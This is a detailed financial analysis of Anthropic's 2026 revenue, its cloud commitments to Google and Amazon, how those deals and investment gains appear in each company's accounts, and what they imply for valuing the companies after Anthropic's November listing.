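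The 48 per cent figure covers sales through the marketplaces. No comparable figure has been published for what the cloud providers buy for themselves, but Anthropic's figures on its largest customers suggest an upper limit. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together accounted for about 25 per cent. In the third quarter, the top five accounted for 21 per cent.

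Anthropic must be counting the businesses that buy through a marketplace as separate customers, because counting each marketplace as one customer would put at least one of the three big cloud providers well above 10 per cent. So the 10 per cent limit should apply to what Google, Amazon or Microsoft buys for itself. Even if all three were among the five largest customers, their own purchases would be less than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the true share could be far smaller.

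### Customers that live on investors' money

A customer can be independent of Google and Amazon and still pay with investors' money. Suppose that in one year an AI start-up earns $4 million from its own users, raises $10 million from venture capitalists and spends $8 million on Claude. Anthropic records $8 million of revenue from an outside customer, but at least half of that money came from the venture capitalists. If they stop investing, the start-up can afford at most $4 million of Claude a year, and less once it has paid its staff.

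This objection was stronger in 2025. Two customers that Anthropic didn't name each provided 12 per cent of its revenue that year, or about $550 million. 程 also recalls an earlier report by The Information that the two largest customers provided about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $4 billion. Some investors guessed that these were Cursor, a start-up's AI coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary.

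If they were right, and the same two customers led in 2025 as a whole, then about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue came from a start-up and another eighth from a company that agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed the names. Both customers' products have paying users, so only part of that revenue could have been investors' money.

By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each provided Anthropic with at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them had provided more than $10 million. Azhar doesn't consider customer concentration a major issue, which seems fair now that the largest customer provides less than a tenth of revenue. But many of these customers could still be start-ups that rely on the same venture capitalists.

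About 40 million smaller customers provided the remaining 26 per cent of revenue over those twelve months. They paid about $230 each on average, close to the $240 cost of a year of the basic paid subscription. Most of them are probably individuals or small firms, not start-ups spending large sums of venture capital. Such start-ups would mostly be among the 11,900 larger customers, alongside businesses such as the consulting firm Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Published figures from the prospectus don't separate these start-ups from the other businesses.

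Anthropic's cash flow gives some idea of how much of this revenue it could afford to lose. Its operating cash flow was 24 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 16 per cent in the third quarter. If customers relying on investors' money had provided a sixth of third-quarter revenue and all had stopped paying, Anthropic's operating cash flow would have been roughly zero, assuming its costs stayed the same. Its costs would in fact have fallen a little, because it would have had fewer requests to process, but it would still have owed its suppliers for capacity it had already ordered.

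AI start-ups can also leave Anthropic while they still have money, because many already use several developers' models. According to Sacra, Cursor built its own coding model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which can be cheaper than paying for Claude. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

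## How the deals appear in the accounts of Google, Amazon and Anthropic

When Anthropic pays Google for computing, Google records cloud revenue. Payments Anthropic still has to make go into Google's backlog. When investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Google reports a profit on the shares it already owns. Amazon's accounts work much the same way. Anthropic's growth improves both suppliers' figures in several places, so a reader can easily count it more than once.

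The profits on Anthropic shares are by far the largest effect of the deals on Google's and Amazon's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, they made up about two-thirds of net income at Amazon and probably about a third at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic's payments for computing make up a much smaller share of the two companies' cloud revenue.

### When a payment counts as revenue

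Under US accounting rules, a supplier records revenue when it delivers what the customer bought, regardless of when the customer signs or pays. Alphabet (2026) says in its second-quarter report that Google Cloud records usage-based revenue as customers use the service. If Anthropic paid $1.2 billion in January for a year of computing and used the same amount every month, Google would record $100 million a month. When Google sells TPU systems outright, it generally records the hardware revenue once the customer takes control of the machines, so a sale can raise revenue in a single quarter, while renting out the same chips adds to revenue for years.

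Buying Anthropic's shares adds nothing to Google's revenue, but overpaying for them would reduce it. A payment from a supplier to its customer can be a disguised discount, so accounting rules require the supplier to deduct it from revenue, except for the fair value of anything separate it receives in return. Suppose Google charges Anthropic $10 billion for computing and pays it a $1 billion loyalty bonus. Google's revenue is then $9 billion. If Google instead spends the $1 billion on Anthropic shares at a fair price, its revenue stays at $10 billion, because the shares are worth what it paid. If those shares were worth only $600 million, the other $400 million would be a discount on the computing, and Google should report revenue of $9.6 billion.

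This rule makes it hard for Google to inflate its revenue by overpaying for Anthropic's shares. In the spring, Google and Amazon instead bought shares at less than half the valuation that other investors were offering. This raises the question of whether Anthropic paid for part of its computing by selling them shares at a discount, in which case the discount could count as extra cloud revenue. Alphabet has to assess whether agreements it signs with one customer at the same time are really a single agreement, but it hasn't published its conclusion about Anthropic.

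The rule concerns only the price of the shares. If Google paid a fair price for its Anthropic shares, and Anthropic then bought $10 billion of computing from Google, Google would report the full $10 billion even if Anthropic could not have afforded the computing without Google's investment. Google's accounts could therefore be correct even if the critics' main worry about demand is justified.

Neither Google nor Amazon publishes how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, but Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit. Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion, and AWS's was $46.0 billion, according to the third-quarter release from Amazon (2026). If Anthropic had paid only Google and Amazon, it would have provided 13 per cent of their combined cloud revenue. The true share was lower because Anthropic also pays SpaceX,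 Microsoft and others.

### Anthropic's share of the backlogs

Backlog depends much more on Anthropic than current revenue does, because Anthropic has signed unusually long contracts. The Information reported in May that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google, which implied that Anthropic made up more than 40 per cent of Google's cloud backlog. Reuters relayed the report in *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (Mishra, 2026) but could not verify it.

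The 40 per cent figure compares the $200 billion with the backlog of over $460 billion that Alphabet reported for the end of March. If Google signed the contract only in April, the March backlog didn't include it, and the contract would have made up about 30 per cent of the new total. But the backlog had grown by over $200 billion in three months, nearly doubling, which suggests that Google had already counted at least one very large new contract.

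The minimum in Anthropic's prospectus gives a much lower share. By the end of September Alphabet's total backlog had reached $567.7 billion, as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum is 21 per cent of that. (Alphabet's total includes some business outside the cloud, but in June that was only about 1 per cent.)

This 21 per cent is also an estimate. The true share would be smaller because Anthropic had used some of the capacity by September, but Google may also have firm orders from Anthropic above the minimum, which would raise it. The further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPU capacity probably isn't in the backlog, at least not in full, because Alphabet leaves out contracts that a customer can cancel and Anthropic's figure depends on conditions not yet met. On the published evidence, Anthropic accounts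 for about a fifth of Google's backlog, roughly half of what readers would have concluded in May.

Alphabet's backlog relies much more heavily on Anthropic after the next two years than during them. In June, Alphabet expected to turn just over half of its $519.5 billion backlog into revenue within 24 months. If Anthropic spent its minimum commitment, which was then $114.5 billion, at an even pace until July 2033, it would provide about $31 billion of that revenue, or 12 per cent, and about a third of everything due later. The real split is probably more uneven, since much of Anthropic's new capacity starts only in 2027.

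Amazon's backlog was about $364 billion at the end of March, according to its first-quarter report (Amazon, 2026). It amended its contract with Anthropic in April, and by the end of September the backlog was $578 billion, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Anthropic's minimum of $110.0 billion is 19 per cent of the September backlog and could explain up to half of the increase since March.

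OpenAI makes up an even larger part of Amazon's backlog than Anthropic. In early 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing commitment of $38 billion. If it had used little of this $138 billion by September, it accounted for 24 per cent of the backlog, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both partly owned by Amazon, together accounted for over 40 per cent. Google's backlog also includes contracts with other companies in which it has invested, such as Crux AI, whose contract is worth $16.8 billion, according to Rijo.

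### How a rise in Anthropic's value becomes profit

Google and Amazon record their shares in a private company at the price they paid. They change that value only if the investment has lost value or if someone buys the same or similar shares at a different price. Any change is included in their profit, so they can report no gain for months and then a large one in the quarter of a funding round.

Amazon accounts for its convertible notes under a different rule. It estimates their fair value every quarter, whether or not anyone has traded, but records the gain in "accumulated other comprehensive income", which is part of shareholders' equity on the balance sheet, rather than in profit. When Amazon converts a note into shares, it moves the gain on that note into profit.

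Both rules contributed to Amazon's gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic's February funding round raised the value of Amazon's preferred shares by $12.3 billion, and Amazon recorded another $4.5 billion when it converted some notes into shares. Judging by the balance sheet, Amazon had paid about $0.4 billion for those notes, and the shares it received were worth about $4.9 billion. Much of that $4.5 billion gain had probably built up in earlier years, but Amazon counted it in profit only when the notes converted.

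In the second quarter, Amazon raised the value of its preferred shares in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion "to reflect observable changes in price related to Anthropic's fundings", according to its report, as quoted by AllMind. The rise in Anthropic's valuation roughly accounts for this increase. Amazon's stake was worth $32.0 billion at the end of March, and in April it bought $5 billion more at about the February price, for a total of $37.0 billion. The February funding round had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. In May, new investors agreed on a valuation of $900 billion before their own $65 billion investment, or 2.37 times the February valuation. Multiplying $37.0 billion by 2.37 gives $87.6 billion, a gain of $50.6 billion.

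The gain therefore came from the price in a single funding round, which left Amazon little freedom to write up its own stake. Critics can still object that Amazon took part in that round.

The table shows how much these gains changed both companies' profits in 2026. The estimates of profit without the gains assume a tax rate of about 23 per cent on gains. That rate comes from Alphabet's third quarter, when an $8.66 billion loss on shares reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

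| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's net income | $30.3 billion | $62.6 billion | $20.7 billion |
| Gains, mostly on Anthropic, before tax | $16.8 billion | $53.4 billion | under $0.1 billion |
| Amazon's net income without them | about $17 billion | about $21 billion | about $21 billion |
| Alphabet's net income | $62.6 billion | $112.1 billion | $26.5 billion |
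| Gains or losses on all shareholdings, before tax | $36.9 billion | $99.0 billion | −$8.7 billion |
| Alphabet's net income without them | about $34 billion | about $36 billion | about $33 billion |

Amazon's figures for the first two quarters come from its earnings releases (Amazon (2026) and Amazon (2026), respectively). The $53.4 billion for the second quarter is all of Amazon's non-operating income, which it attributed primarily to Anthropic. For the third quarter, the table includes only Amazon's $39 million adjustment to its preferred shares.

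Google and Amazon both reported profits that swung sharply over the year, but their profits without the investment gains hardly moved. A reader who saw only net income would think that Amazon's business had doubled in the spring and collapsed in the summer. For this reason, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) advised investors in *Amazon postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, to view Amazon's unusually large second-quarter earnings "in context". Amazon disclosed the Anthropic gains near the top of each release.

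Amazon's net income also leaves out most of its gain on Anthropic. The value of its Anthropic notes rose from $42.2 billion in March to $146.2 billion in September, and its net income included none of that $104 billion increase. Amazon carried its whole position at about $74 billion in March, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), and at $238.7 billion on 30 September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Preferred shares made up $92.5 billion of the September total. Amazon had paid $18 billion for the whole position.

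### How much of Alphabet's gain came from Anthropic

Alphabet doesn't break down its investment gains by company. In *Google’s business did great*, Molla attributed the first-quarter gains largely to stakes in private companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. In the second quarter, Alphabet's net income was $112.11 billion (Fortune, 2026), and its gains included $77.5 billion on unlisted companies and $21.4 billion on listed and other shares. SpaceX went public in June, and Alphabet's stake in it was worth $94.1 billion at the end of that month.

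Alphabet's remaining unlisted shares were worth $124.3 billion and consisted mainly of what it calls "our investment in a private company". The company is almost certainly Anthropic. Alphabet also lists a $20.0 billion commitment to fund a private company if it meets operational and financial milestones through 2030, which matches the agreement in Anthropic's prospectus.

The same report supports the view that Google put $10 billion into Anthropic's May round. The total Alphabet had paid for its shares in unlisted companies rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Google's two purchases would add $20 billion to that total, and it would fall slightly because SpaceX left the unlisted group.

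Alphabet revalued $87.9 billion of unlisted shares during the second quarter. If nearly all of these were Anthropic shares, and the shares that Google bought in May stayed at their $10 billion cost, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $98 billion. Journalists have tended to overestimate the stake. In June, Nolan put it at roughly $135 billion by taking 14 per cent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, but that is more than the value of all Alphabet's unlisted shares.

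On the same assumption, Alphabet's gain on Anthropic was about $51 billion, because shares worth $87.9 billion after the May round would have been worth $37 billion at February's price. That is almost the same as Amazon's gain and about half of Alphabet's total gain for the quarter. Much of the other half probably came from SpaceX. After tax, the Anthropic gain would be about $39 billion, or 35 per cent of Alphabet's net income.

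SpaceX or other listed shares probably explain most of the third-quarter loss too. Anthropic held no funding round that summer, so Alphabet had no new price at which to revalue its stake in Anthropic. Xinhua reported that Alphabet had gained $10.73 billion on shares in the same quarter of 2025, which made the fall in profit look worse.

The November listing changes this pattern because Anthropic's shares now have a daily market price. 中财网's *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026) estimates that each $10 move in Anthropic's share price over a quarter could change Alphabet's earnings by about $1.10 a share. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share in the third quarter. The estimate implies that Google holds about 1.75 billion Anthropic shares. Without the shares it bought at the listing, Google's stake would have been worth about $96 billion at the May price, close to the $98 billion estimated above.

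### One set of notes with two values

Amazon owns all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes. Amazon records them as an asset and Anthropic records them as a debt. On 30 September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, a difference of $15.7 billion.

Almost all of the notes' value comes from the right to exchange them for 1.84 billion shares. The loan itself is only $6.2 billion. Dividing each company's figure by the number of shares gives the share price that it implies:

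| What the company valued | Value per Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| Amazon's preferred shares, in Amazon's accounts | $56.40 |
| Price in Anthropic's May funding round | $58.90 |
| The notes, in Anthropic's accounts | $70.91 |
| The notes, in Amazon's accounts | $79.44 |

Cape Fear Advisors, which calculated these prices, says some difference between the two values of the notes is normal. Anthropic, as the borrower, has to allow for its own credit risk, and each company makes its own assumptions about when and how Amazon will be able to sell. But credit risk can't explain much of the gap, because Amazon expects to receive shares rather than repayment. The companies have not explained the rest.

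A more likely cause is that each company had to guess the price of a stock market listing still seven weeks away. Anthropic's first price range was $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic had valued the notes near the bottom of that range, and Amazon had valued them just above the top. Anthropic then sold shares at $83, so both guesses were too low, Amazon's by less. That doesn't prove Amazon was right in September, because investors learned more about Anthropic in the meantime.

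The gap between Amazon's own two figures is wider. On the same day, Amazon valued its notes at $79.44 per Anthropic share and its preferred shares at $56.40. Both values followed the rules, because the notes' value included the expected listing, while the preferred shares had to stay near the price of the last funding round. Amazon's whole position would have been worth about $277 billion at the higher price and about $196 billion at the lower one. The $238.7 billion in its accounts combines both methods, so it is not a reliable estimate of what Amazon could have sold its stake for.

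### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Rijo reported that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was $0.7 billion. Most of the difference came from the same notes.

Anthropic reports a larger loss when investors value it more highly, because the notes Amazon can exchange for Anthropic shares become worth more. Suppose Amazon holds a $337 note that it can exchange for 100 shares. When the shares are worth $20 each, the note is worth about $2,000, and Anthropic records a debt of that amount. If the shares rise to $70, Anthropic records a debt of $7,000 and a loss of $5,000, even though it has paid nothing and will probably settle the debt by issuing 100 shares.

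These charges came to $94.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic attributes them to "increases in our enterprise valuation". They have nothing to do with the cost of running Claude, so the $80.7 billion is not evidence that Anthropic sells below cost.

The charge reflects a real dilution of Anthropic's other shareholders. Amazon can get shares for $3.37 each that other investors bought for $83, which leaves those investors with a smaller part of the company. But the size of the loss depends on the legal form of Amazon's early investment. If Amazon had bought ordinary shares at $3.37 instead, it would own just as much, and Anthropic would have reported no loss.

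For the notes, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge", as Cape Fear Advisors wrote in July, before the prospectus came out. But its example, Amazon's $12.3 billion first-quarter gain, was mainly a gain on preferred shares, and companies don't normally record a loss when their own shares become more valuable. Comparing Amazon's and Anthropic's net results for 2026 is almost meaningless, because most of the gain in Amazon's reported profit has no matching loss at Anthropic, and most of Anthropic's loss matches a gain that Amazon left out of its profit.

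Such charges may continue after the listing because only some of the notes converted into shares. If Anthropic's share price falls, the company will record a gain under the same rule.

### What the companies don't have to disclose

Alphabet didn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings up to mid-November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. US rules require companies to disclose "material" information, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important, and each company makes the initial judgement. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, about 4 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. The disclosure rules on large customers start at 10 per cent of revenue, and even then a company can give the percentage without the name. Alphabet reports its unlisted shares as totals for the whole portfolio.

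Cape Fear Advisors found that the size of the contract relative to revenue mostly explains which companies name Anthropic. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, named Anthropic because their contract was worth 39 per cent of its annual revenue. Microsoft, whose contract was worth 2.1 per cent, did not name it. Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic even though their contract is worth only 1.5 per cent of its revenue.

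Size is a much weaker reason for not naming Anthropic in the case of Google's investment than in the case of the cloud contract. A stake that probably produced a third of a quarter's net income is important to investors by any ordinary standard. Alphabet also names SpaceX, a stake of similar size, in the same report that calls Anthropic "a private company". Leaving Anthropic unnamed may well be within the rules, but it makes the accounts harder to use, because a reader has to match a $20 billion commitment against another company's prospectus to find out which investment is moving Alphabet's profit.

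Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's prospectus leaves Google and Amazon out of its sections on major shareholders and related parties because their shares in Anthropic carry no votes. US rules on related parties cover directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a company's voting shares, on the assumption that influence comes with votes.

The companies have disclosed these relationships but not most of the amounts. If Google and Amazon had been related parties, Anthropic would have had to set out its dealings with each of them in one place. No published account gives what Anthropic paid Google for computing in any quarter of 2026. That figure is needed to measure how much of Google Cloud's growth comes from a company that Google helps to fund.

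Disclosure of smaller relationships is also incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found eighteen relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Anthropic didn't mention Akamai, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about a chip financing, but called it "a customer" in the official filing about its guarantee. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic.

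### Which figures count the same growth twice

Suppose Anthropic's annual sales rise by $1 billion and it spends $500 million of that on Google Cloud. At the 36 per cent margin that Google Cloud reported in the third quarter, Google earns an extra $180 million a year before tax. If investors keep valuing Anthropic at 20 times its run-rate revenue, Anthropic's value rises by $20 billion and Google's 13.4 per cent stake gains $2.7 billion. The gain on the shares is 15 times the extra annual cloud profit, but Google records that gain only once, while it earns the cloud profit every year that Anthropic keeps buying.

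Google's cloud revenue from Anthropic is payment for computing that Google has delivered, while the gain on its Anthropic stake reflects other investors' estimates of what Anthropic will earn in future. Google can report both without counting the same money twice, although both would shrink if Claude's sales did.

Adding certain figures together causes double counting. An analyst who values Alphabet at 20 times its net income and then adds the value of its Anthropic stake has counted the stake twice, because net income already includes the gain on it. Applying the multiple to that gain also treats a one-off gain as if it would recur every year. Adding Google's backlog to a forecast of its cloud revenue is a similar mistake, because the backlog turns into that revenue. Estimates of the whole AI industry's sales have the same problem. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 for Claude and Anthropic pays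 $58 of it to cloud providers, the companies together report $158 of revenue from a customer who spent $100. This isn't peculiar to circular financing, since adding a miller's sales of flour to a baker's sales of bread also counts the flour twice, but it does make the industry look larger than its customers' spending.

Operating income avoids these overlaps. It excludes gains on shares, and it counts cloud revenue only once Google or Amazon has supplied the computing, after deducting the cost of chips, power and staff. In the third quarter, AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion and Google Cloud had $11.1 billion. These figures still include income from any computing that Anthropic could buy only because its suppliers had invested in it, and the published accounts don't show how much that was.

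## What the deals mean for judging AI valuations

Google and Amazon did not set the price of Anthropic's shares in 2026. In the spring they bought at a price that other investors had agreed in February. By November the price had more than tripled, and each time it rose, most of the money came from investors who sell Anthropic nothing, so the price was probably not rigged. But these investors may all expect too much of AI, and the deals make it easy to overvalue Google, Amazon and Anthropic even when the figures are accurate.

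### Anthropic's price from February to December 2026

| | Price per share | Value of the company | Value as a multiple of run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February funding round | about $25 | $380 billion | 27 |
| Google's and Amazon's purchases, announced in April | about $25 | $380 billion (often reported as $350 billion) | 13 |
| May funding round | $58.90 | $965 billion | 21 |
| Public offering, priced on 18 November | $83 | about $1.5 trillion | 19 |
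| End of first day's trading, 19 November | $97.17 | about $1.75 trillion | 22 |
| End of trading, 24 November | $81.91 | about $1.5 trillion | 18 |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $2.2 trillion | 27 |

The February price per share is estimated from the May price. The multiples for November and December use Sacra's estimate that run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October.

The Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the February round. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the May round, according to Fortune (2026). Of the $65 billion raised in May, $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had already promised it, and $50 billion from other investors.

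The day before Anthropic priced its public offering, it still expected to sell shares for $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The final price was $83. The public bought $93.5 billion of shares at that price, and seven suppliers and other technology companies bought another $26.0 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the close, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The two figures almost certainly use different share counts. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, which gives $1.3 trillion. Adding the shares it may still have to issue, for example to Amazon in exchange for its convertible notes, brings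 the count to about 18 billion and the value to $1.75 trillion. The May valuation of $965 billion also included such shares, so it is comparable to the $1.75 trillion figure.

The first-day gain soon disappeared. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokerages stayed positive. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price.

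### Whether the suppliers raised the price

Google and Amazon didn't raise the price in the spring. They paid about 13 times run-rate revenue, the lowest multiple in the table, and by May investors valued the shares Google bought for its first $10 billion at about $24 billion.

The April reports of offers valuing Anthropic at more than $800 billion turned out to be credible. Five weeks after the Google deal became public, investors agreed to value the company at $900 billion, not counting the money they were putting in. But investors may not have been offering that much in March, when Google signed its agreement.

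In May, the outside investors had $50 billion of their own and their clients' money at stake. If the shares were worth only half the price, those investors overpaid by $25 billion. Dragoneer, Sequoia, GIC, Coatue and another investment firm, ICONIQ, had also invested in the February round, so a higher price in May raised the value of their older shares on paper. That gave them some reason to accept a high price, but they had to pay for the new shares immediately and would only realize the gain on the old ones when they sold.

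In November the suppliers agreed how many dollars to invest before they knew the share price. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that their $26.0 billion bought 38 million fewer shares at $83 than it would have at $74, the middle of Anthropic's expected range. Google still gained from the higher price. It got about 15 million fewer new shares, worth $1.2 billion, but the roughly 1.6 billion shares it already owned were worth almost $15 billion more.

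The suppliers may also have supported the November price by providing 22 per cent of the money raised. Without them, Anthropic would have had to sell the public about 28 per cent more stock to raise the same total, and it might have had to accept a lower price. This effect is probably modest, since the public paid more for its shares than Anthropic had expected.

### What a market price can't settle

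Before the listing, a sceptic could only decline to buy Anthropic's shares. Suppose ten funds value a company at from $400 billion to $1.3 trillion, and it needs money from only three of them. It will sell to the three most optimistic, and the price will reflect their opinion. Wang and Chen cite research finding that optimists can set the price when pessimists have no good way to bet against them. On a stock market, pessimists can borrow shares and sell them. Optimists could still outweigh them at Anthropic, because the public offering covered only about 8.5 per cent of the shares outstanding.

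The public price is also better evidence against rigging than any funding round could be. To keep a traded share at $120, Google would have to keep buying from everyone who wanted to sell at that price, not just announce that the share is worth $120.

But honest buyers can all make the same mistake. Suppose an oil company auctions a field, and ten rivals bid using the same geological survey. If the survey shows twice as much oil as there is, the winner will pay far too much even though nobody cheated. Investors in Anthropic likewise rely on the same few figures, especially its sales growth. If start-ups spending venture capital account for part of those sales, or if a shortage of computing power has made demand look more lasting than it is, the market price will include the error. Public investors also set Cisco's share price before the crash that began in March 2000.

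Anthropic's first weeks of trading also suggest that investors agree on little. The price rose by almost 60 per cent between the low of 24 November and 4 December, and the company's long-term prospects can't have changed that much in ten days.

### Adjusting the value of Google and Amazon

The easiest correction for circular financing is to take fair-value gains out of a supplier's profit before applying a price-to-earnings ratio, which values a company at a multiple of one year's profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon marked up its preferred shares in Anthropic by $50.5 billion, or about $39 billion after tax. At 25 times earnings, that gain would add about $970 billion to an estimate of Amazon's value, though Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in its accounts in September. An analyst should apply the ratio to the profit from Amazon's own business and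 then add the stake once, at its market value, less the tax due on a sale.

Analysts also need to exclude losses on shareholdings when they value Google's business. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, and an analyst who includes that loss will undervalue the business.

A less obvious error is to add the stake and the profit on the cloud contract, both at full value. They are separate assets, but both depend on Anthropic's success. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic thrives:

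| | Anthropic thrives (60 per cent) | Anthropic struggles (40 per cent) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's stake | $200 billion | $20 billion | $128 billion |
| Profit on the cloud contract | $60 billion | $15 billion | $42 billion |
| Total | $260 billion | $35 billion | $170 billion |

In this invented example, Google's stake will trade at about $128 billion if the market prices the shares sensibly, because buyers already allow for the chance that Anthropic fails. An analyst who adds the full $60 billion of contract profit gets $188 billion, which is $18 billion too much, because the contract profit also needs to be discounted for that chance. The total is riskier than it would be for two unrelated assets, because the stake and the contract succeed or fail together, leaving Google with either $260 billion or $35 billion.

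A supplier's backlog also needs a discount when the supplier has funded the customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion is about a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog. A mild discount allows only for the risk that Anthropic doesn't pay. For illustration, if an analyst expects to lose 20 per cent of the commitment, the discount is about $24 billion, or 4 per cent of Alphabet's backlog.

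A harsher correction first subtracts the $40 billion that Google promised to invest, on the view that Google would only be getting its own money back. That leaves $81.3 billion, or $65 billion after the 20 per cent discount, and the whole backlog shrinks by 10 per cent. This correction works best as a lower limit. It is probably too severe for 2026, when Anthropic could have paid its bills without that year's investments, but it would have been reasonable for a contract signed in 2024.

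These corrections matter more for Amazon, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies' commitments make up about $248 billion of Amazon's $578 billion backlog. The mild correction reduces that backlog by 9 per cent. The harsher one, which also subtracts the $75 billion that Amazon has promised them since February, reduces it by 19 per cent.

### Treating Anthropic's commitments as debt

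Minimum commitments make Anthropic's own shares riskier, even if it never borrows, because they work like a loan with fixed repayments. Two AI developers might each expect $100 billion of revenue and $60 billion of computing costs, but one can cancel capacity it doesn't need while the other must pay regardless. If revenue is only $50 billion, the first halves its computing bill and has $20 billion left for other costs. The second still pays $60 billion and is $10 billion short.

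To compare such a contract with a loan, an analyst converts the future payments into a present value, the sum that would cover them if it earned interest until they fell due. A reasonable rate is 9 per cent, which Broadcom charges Anthropic on its notes. If Anthropic pays its minimums in equal yearly amounts, the present value is about $86 billion for the Google commitment and about $71 billion for the Amazon one. The total, $157 billion, is about a tenth of Anthropic's value at the offer price.

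Google and Amazon account for only part of what Anthropic owes. Sacra puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 and about half of the total due before 2031. At a 9 per cent discount rate, their present value is roughly $540 billion if the later payments fall evenly until 2045. Anthropic's customers had contracts to buy only $13.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave, and Anthropic couldn't easily get out of its own commitments if they did.

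Subtracting the whole $540 billion from Anthropic's value, as if it were debt, would be wrong. Anthropic will receive computing capacity for each payment, whereas a borrower has already received the money it owes. A forecast of Anthropic's profits also already includes the cost of that capacity, so subtracting the commitments as well would count that cost twice.

Anthropic's orders resemble debt only to the extent that it must pay for capacity it turns out not to need. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that it can use only half of what it has ordered and can't resell the other half, which costs $270 billion. The expected waste is about $68 billion, or between 4 and 5 per cent of Anthropic's value at the offer price. The analyst can subtract this amount if the forecast hasn't already allowed for that outcome.

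The unlucky case would be much worse than the average. Anthropic would owe $270 billion for idle machines while its sales were disappointing. It held about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $117 billion at the listing. Together, those sums would not quite cover the cost of the idle machines in present-value terms.

### What a valuation of $965 billion required

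In June 2026, before Anthropic had published its accounts, Harrison Rolfes (2026) of the research firm PitchBook calculated in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* how much free cash flow would justify the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and equipment. He assumed that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year and that growth slows to 3 per cent a year after 2030.

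His answer was $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. The arithmetic is easy to check. If free cash flow is $133 billion in 2030 and then grows by 3 per cent a year, the company will be worth next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the two rates:

$133 billion × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $1,522 billion

An investor who wants 12 per cent a year would pay about $967 billion for that four years earlier.

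Rolfes expected a mature Anthropic to turn 30 to 35 per cent of revenue into free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Starting from $50 billion, that means growing by 62 to 73 per cent a year. He also set out three scenarios:

| | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | under 35 per cent | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
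| Middle | 40–50 per cent | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Optimistic | 55 per cent or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Gross margin normally means the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Rolfes had no figure for that cost, so he subtracted Anthropic's entire compute bill, including the cost of developing new models. On that basis he calculated a margin of 29 per cent for the first quarter of 2026 and projected 44 per cent for the second.

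The prospectus gives a margin of about 28 per cent for the first quarter and 52 per cent for the second, so Rolfes was right about the first and too cautious about the second. He called the third quarter "the real test", and the margin fell to 42 per cent, near the bottom of the 40 to 50 per cent that he thought the valuation required. The margin was far higher on the usual definition, since Kahn's figure for the cost of running Claude for customers implies about 85 per cent for the first half of the year. But Rolfes's stricter measure is more useful here, because Anthropic would soon lose customers if it stopped developing models.

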